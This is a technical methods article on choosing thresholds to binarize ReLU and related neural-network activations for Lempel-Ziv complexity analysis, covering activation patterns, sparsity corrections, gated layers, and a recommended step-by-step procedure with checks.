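Suppose a ReLU unit's input is Gaussian with a mean of −1.28 and a standard deviation of 1. The input is positive 10 per cent of the time, so the output is zero for the other 90 per cent and its median is 0, as in a sparse spike train. If samples at or above the median become 1s, every sample is a 1, and Lempel-Ziv parsing splits the string into two words however irregularly the unit fires. If only samples strictly above the median become 1s, p is 0.10, which correctly matches the fraction of time the unit is active.

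The unit's mean output is 0.047. Its input exceeds this value with a probability of 0.092, so a threshold at the mean turns about 8 per cent of the nonzero activations into zeros. The loss is larger for a unit that is active more often. If the input has a mean of 0, the unit outputs zero half the time and its mean output is 0.40. Only 34.5 per cent of samples reach that value, so 31 per cent of the nonzero activations become zeros.

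| Threshold | Zero on 90% of inputs: p | H(p) | Zero on 50% of inputs: p | H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Median, at or above | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 or 1.00 | 1.00 or 0 |
| Median, strictly above | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.092 | 0.44 | 0.345 | 0.93 |
| Two-cluster | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The busier unit has two possible values in the second row because its median is unstable. If 499 of its 1,000 samples are zero, the median is a small positive number, p is 0.50, and the unit looks random. If 501 are zero, the median is 0, every sample becomes a 1, and the unit looks constant.

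The invented series from the first section shows the same effects on a short string. Subtracting 5 from each sample and applying ReLU gives

0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 4

The rule "above zero" gives 0001101001000101, which has six words. Using the mean, 0.94, as the threshold happens to give the same string. The two-cluster threshold, 1.71, turns both activations of 1 into zeros and leaves five words. Using the median with the rule "at or above" gives sixteen ones, which make two words.

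As with voltages, one very large value can also raise the mean enough to turn a unit's other activations into zeros.

### Tertiles, ordinal patterns and the Hilbert amplitude

For the unit that is zero 90 per cent of the time, both tertile thresholds are 0. Under "at or above", every sample gets the top symbol. Under "strictly above", zeros get the bottom symbol, positive values get the top one, and the middle one never occurs. This gives the same string as "above zero", but with different symbols. Its score is still 37 per cent lower, because length normalization divides by a larger reference value with k = 3 than with k = 2.

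Tertiles do add some information for the unit that is zero half the time. Under "strictly above", half the samples get the bottom symbol, a sixth get the middle one and a third get the top one. Under "at or above", the bottom symbol never occurs, so zeros and weak activations get the same symbol.

When ties are ordered oldest first, ordinal patterns encode three successive zeros as 123, the same pattern as a steady rise. If samples are independent and 90 per cent are zero, such runs occur 73 per cent of the time. Overall, 123 accounts for 81 per cent of the patterns, while three of the six patterns occur less than 0.5 per cent of the time each. Breaking ties at random would encode runs of zeros as noise, and giving ties separate symbols would still leave most of the symbol sequence representing runs of zeros.

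The Hilbert amplitude is unsuitable because the transform spreads each activation into the zeros around it. For a single activation of 1 among 999 zeros, the amplitude is about 0.64 one sample away, 0.21 three samples away and 0.13 five samples away, and it is almost zero at even distances. A threshold at the mean amplitude gives about 100 ones for a unit that fired once, so the string mostly reflects the transform rather than the unit's activity.

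### Reasons for a threshold at zero

A threshold at zero shows whether a unit passes its input on. A small change in the input changes the output by the same amount when the input is above zero, and has no effect when it is below. The output must be strictly above zero to count as active, because every ReLU output is at or above zero. *CantorNet* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser, 2024) states the same rule, in which a value becomes 1 if it is strictly positive and 0 otherwise.

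The string also stays the same if we rescale a unit without changing the network's outputs. For example, we can triple the unit's incoming weights and its bias (the constant added to its input) and divide its outgoing weights by three. Its activations become three times as large, but the same ones are positive. Thresholding at the median or mean also gives the same string after rescaling, but a threshold of zero has the advantage that an input's symbol does not depend on which other inputs are in the dataset.

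ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations of a ReLU layer generally changes what the network computes. The problem that rotation caused in the residual stream therefore does not arise here. Reordering the units does not change the computation, so their order in a combined string is still arbitrary.

The best reason for choosing zero is that the symbols of all the hidden units together determine which function the network applies to an input. The list of these zeros and ones for one input is called an activation pattern. In a network built only from weighted sums and ReLU, each pattern determines an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. A simple example of such a network has one input x, two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), and an output equal to the first unit minus twice the second.

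| Input | Activation pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x at or below 0 | 00 | 0 |
| x above 0 and up to 1 | 10 | x |
| x above 1 | 11 | 2 − x |

The pattern 01 never occurs. Thresholding each unit at its mean would not separate these cases. If the inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the first unit's mean activation is 0.5, so x = −1 and x = 0.3 get the same symbols although the network treats them differently.

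Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, write out the general case. For a network with L hidden layers, the output near an input x is Kx + c, where

K = W_L D_L W_(L−1) D_(L−1) ⋯ W_1 D_1 W_0

The W matrices contain the weights. Each D is a diagonal matrix with one layer's zeros and ones on its diagonal, so multiplying by it removes the silent units and leaves the others unchanged. The constant c depends on the same zeros and ones. Within one activation pattern, the whole network multiplies its input by a single matrix and adds c.

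### How many patterns occur

N hidden units could in principle produce 2^N patterns, but far fewer usually exist. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region. For random weights and biases that satisfy some mild conditions, they proved that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

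(T · N)^d / d!

where d is the number of input dimensions, N is at least d, and T is a constant that depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. The maximum possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but this average does not.

To create many regions, a typical unit would have to switch on and off repeatedly as the network's input moves in a straight line. The unit's own input would have to cross zero each time, which takes either very large gradients or a bias placed precisely within a small oscillation. Neither is likely at the start of training, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that both are hard to learn.

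In one test, the networks had 96 units in three layers of 32, which gives 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) possible patterns. The predicted number of regions in a two-dimensional input space is 96²/2 = 4,608, and the networks started near this value. Training them to memorize random labels for random points increased the number only by a small factor. In networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the number of regions in two-dimensional slices through the space of images also stayed near its initial value.

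A real dataset can still produce many patterns. If a network has N units and more than N input dimensions, the bound on the number of patterns is 2^N. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with 96 units the bound is 2^96, and each of the 60,000 training images could have its own pattern. Whole patterns may then recur too rarely to serve as joint symbols, so a combined binary string is safer.

A network can also have many activation regions but compute a relatively simple function. Hanin and Rolnick note that if ReLU zeroes out a whole layer, many activation regions merge into one linear region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes several competing definitions of a linear region. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that neighbouring regions in trained networks often have nearly the same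 linear function, so counting them overstates how nonlinear the network is. A high Lempel-Ziv score could overstate the network's nonlinearity in the same way.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity as the density of region boundaries around typical inputs, averaged over small random changes to the biases. They also describe experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the training data dropped sharply late in training, as the networks became harder to fool with small changes to the input. If neighbouring inputs come to share patterns, an "above zero" string should become more repetitive, but these experiments did not measure Lempel-Ziv complexity.

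After every training batch, Pérez-Corral and colleagues measured the fraction of zeros and ones that had flipped for a fixed set of inputs and compared it with the size of the weight updates. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the patterns changed less over the course of training, relative to their own peak, than the weights did. The exception was a small network trained on MNIST. The ratio between the two changes was 12 for GPT-2 but only 1.05 to 1.23 for three small networks. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) reports that patterns on a two-class version of MNIST kept switching even late in training. An "above zero" score can therefore miss late learning that adjusts the weights without changing the patterns, but the patterns may still be changing at that stage.

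### Magnitude, sparsity and silent units

The most obvious objection to "above zero" is that it gives activations of 0.001 and 10 the same symbol. Zhu and colleagues, who wanted to compress activations without loss, provide a way to judge the size of the omission. If each activation is independent, a fraction ρ of them are zero, and all positive values are equally likely, the information per activation is

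H(ρ) + (1 − ρ)(d − 1) bits

where d is the number of bits used to store a number. The first term records which activations are positive and the second records their values. For 16-bit numbers and Nemotron-H's 92.7 per cent zeros, the terms are 0.38 and 1.09 bits, so "above zero" keeps about a quarter of the total. With 50 per cent zeros it keeps less than an eighth. Real values are not equally likely, so the second term is too high, but the threshold clearly discards a lot.

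The discarded values affect the network's output but not which linear function it applies, so whether losing them matters depends on the question. Three symbols keep some of this information: zero, positive but below the unit's median positive activation, and positive at or above that median. This is better than dividing activations into tertiles because zero always has its own symbol.

Another objection is that the score follows sparsity. Zhu and colleagues trained Modded-NanoGPT, a small language model, and found that the share of zeros rose quickly from about 50 to 82 per cent. This lowers the maximum length-normalized score from 1 to 0.68, so training would appear to reduce complexity even if the order of the zeros and ones remained random. The corrections for a biased coin remove most of this effect, but they become unreliable when there are very few ones.

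Sparsity can also vary from token to token. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* that the largest number of active units for any token was often orders of magnitude above the average. Shuffling each unit separately preserves how often that unit fires but evens out these differences between tokens. The recording's Lempel-Ziv complexity can then be well below that of its shuffled version simply because some tokens activate many units at once. A stricter shuffle preserves both how often each unit fires and how many units fire at each token. It repeatedly picks two units and two tokens where one unit fires only at the first token and the other only at the second, then swaps which unit fires at which token.

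Silent units add repetition that has nothing to do with the active ones. Suppose 64 of 128 units never fire and the other 64 behave like independent fair coins. For a long combined string, the scores are:

| Normalization | Silent units kept | Silent units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.50 | 1 |
| Entropy, or shuffling the whole string | 0.62 | 1 |
| Shuffling each unit separately | 1 | 1 |

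The error is in the opposite direction when a researcher scores each unit separately and averages the results. Every silent unit then gets a shuffle-normalized score of 1, as any constant string does. Units that are always on cause the same problems.

Lewandowski and colleagues remove constant units in some of their diagrams. In their smallest network, the patterns for three regions are 10111, 00101 and 01111. The third and fifth units are always 1, and without them the patterns are 101, 000 and 011, which are still distinct. Whether a unit is silent depends on the dataset, however. A unit that fires on one input in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent on 1,000 inputs. When comparing two conditions, researchers should remove only units that are constant in both, because a unit that falls silent in one condition is part of the difference.

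Another limitation is that activation patterns depend on the particular network, not only on the function it computes. Lewandowski and colleagues construct two ReLU networks with the same decision boundary, a jagged line that becomes more detailed with each level k. One network needs a number of units proportional to k, while the other needs up to a number proportional to 2^k. Their activation patterns differ in length and content, so their Lempel-Ziv scores can differ even though the networks classify every input identically.

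### Models without exact zeros

GELU and SiLU have largely replaced ReLU in language models, according to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026). They shrink small inputs instead of setting them to zero, as *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains. The symbol 0 therefore no longer means that the unit is inactive.

Squared ReLU is the main exception. It squares every positive input and returns zero for the rest, so the "above zero" string is the same as for ReLU. Zhu and colleagues list the Nemotron models and Modded-NanoGPT among the models that use it, and *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) reports that it naturally makes more than 90 per cent of activations zero. However, the function within one pattern contains squares, so it is no longer linear.

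Many models, including the Llama models, have gated layers, which multiply the activation function's output (the gate) by a second number that can be negative. Cetin and colleagues used ReLU for the gate and added a mild penalty on large activations during training. This made over 99 per cent of the activations zero with little effect on performance. The threshold should apply to the gate because an active unit can have a negative product, which a threshold of zero would count as inactive.

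| Activations | "Above zero" marks | Suitable for detecting silence? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or squared ReLU | Active units | Yes |
| Layer with a ReLU gate | Open gates | Yes, if applied to the gate |
| ReLU on both the gate and the other factor (dReLU) | Units where both are positive | Yes |
| GELU or SiLU, ungated | Units with positive input | No |
| Layer with a SiLU or GELU gate | The sign of a product | No |

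Even in a transformer that uses plain ReLU, the activation pattern fixes a linear function only within each feed-forward layer, not for the whole model. Pérez-Corral and colleagues exclude attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, because it is not piecewise linear.

When a model's activations are not exactly zero, researchers have to decide which ones count as nearly zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activations with the largest absolute values until those values add up to a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, a share of 80 per cent keeps two of the five and a share of 90 per cent keeps three, so the fraction of ones depends on the chosen share.

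Szatkowski and colleagues choose the threshold by finding the highest proportion of zeros that preserves at least 99 per cent of the model's accuracy. This gives the threshold a practical meaning, but the proportion varied with the model, the part of the layer and the task. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that refines a whole text in steps, it ranged from 51 to 83 per cent of the intermediate activations across tasks. A Lempel-Ziv study would have to fix one proportion in advance and report results for several others.

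Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, often to make the activations easier to interpret. The feature values usually come from ReLU or from a rule that keeps only the K largest, so most are exactly zero and zero is a natural threshold. A value above zero, coded as 1, means that the autoencoder used the feature, not that a unit in the original model was active, and which features it uses depends on how it was trained.

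The features can also be extremely sparse. If 32 of 16,384 features are active for each token, p is about 0.002 and H(p) is 0.02 bits, so entropy normalization multiplies the score by 49. Over 10,000 tokens, an average feature fires about 20 times, so a few chance activations could change its score considerably.

### Networks with binary units

In a binarized neural network, each weight and activation has one of two values. The network applies the threshold itself, and later layers receive only the result, so the objection about magnitude does not apply. A Lempel-Ziv analysis of the activations would need no further symbolization. As with spike trains, the fraction of ones could still vary, and the analysis would need to correct for this.

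Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, studied such networks, but they measured the complexity of the weights and did not use Lempel-Ziv complexity. They trained networks of five sizes on small images of digits, 200 times for each size. They then cut each weight matrix into 4 × 4 blocks of zeros and ones and compared two measures. Entropy depends only on how often each block occurs. For each distinct block, the Block Decomposition Method estimates the length of the shortest program that could produce it and adds only the logarithm of the number of copies.

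Both measures fell as the training error fell. In the smallest network, the correlation with the error was 0.72 to 0.81 for the Block Decomposition Method and 0.45 to 0.53 for entropy (95 per cent confidence intervals). In the largest, it was 0.91 for the Block Decomposition Method and 0.85 to 0.87 for entropy. But when the images and labels were random, the correlations were still 0.72 to 0.77 and 0.76 to 0.80, respectively. Much of the relation may therefore arise because the measures and the error all decline during any successful training. The study supports a link between learning and simpler weights, but it does not show how a Lempel-Ziv score of the activations would change, because activations can become more varied while weights become simpler.

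*Assessing Simplification Levels in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2024) applied a Lempel-Ziv compressor to the outputs of ordinary networks. Six networks that learned to recognize digits had compressed outputs of similar length. A seventh, which failed to learn and reached only 11 per cent accuracy, had much shorter ones. A low Lempel-Ziv score can therefore mean that a network has stopped responding to its input, which is another reason to report accuracy and the fraction of ones alongside it.

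### A defensible calculation

For a network with ReLU or squared ReLU, the following procedure avoids the main problems:

1. Choose a sequence with a meaningful order, and give every network or condition the same inputs in that order.
2. Record the activations immediately after ReLU, or the gate in a gated layer. Do this before any conversion to 8-bit numbers, which can round small positive values to zero.
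3. Write 1 for every activation strictly above zero and 0 for the rest.
4. Remove units that are constant in all the conditions, and count how many were always off and how many always on.
5. Choose the same number of remaining units for each condition, combine their symbols one time step after another, and count the LZ76 words.
6. Shuffle each unit's symbols separately over time, count the words again, and divide the original count by the average from many shuffles.
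7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with different random selections and orders of units, and report the average and the spread.

It is also worth setting a minimum fraction of ones before looking at the results. The remaining choices need checks, most of which take little extra computing time:

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Fraction of ones for each unit, layer and condition | A difference that comes from sparsity |
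| Number of active units at each time step | A few inputs that activate many units at once |
| Shuffling that also preserves those numbers | Whether such inputs explain the score |
| Small random changes to the biases | A score that depends on activations barely above zero |
| Three symbols instead of two | An effect in the size of the activations |
| The same architecture before training | How much of the score comes from the inputs and the architecture |
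| Constant, periodic and random inputs | Errors in the code, and how far the score follows the input |
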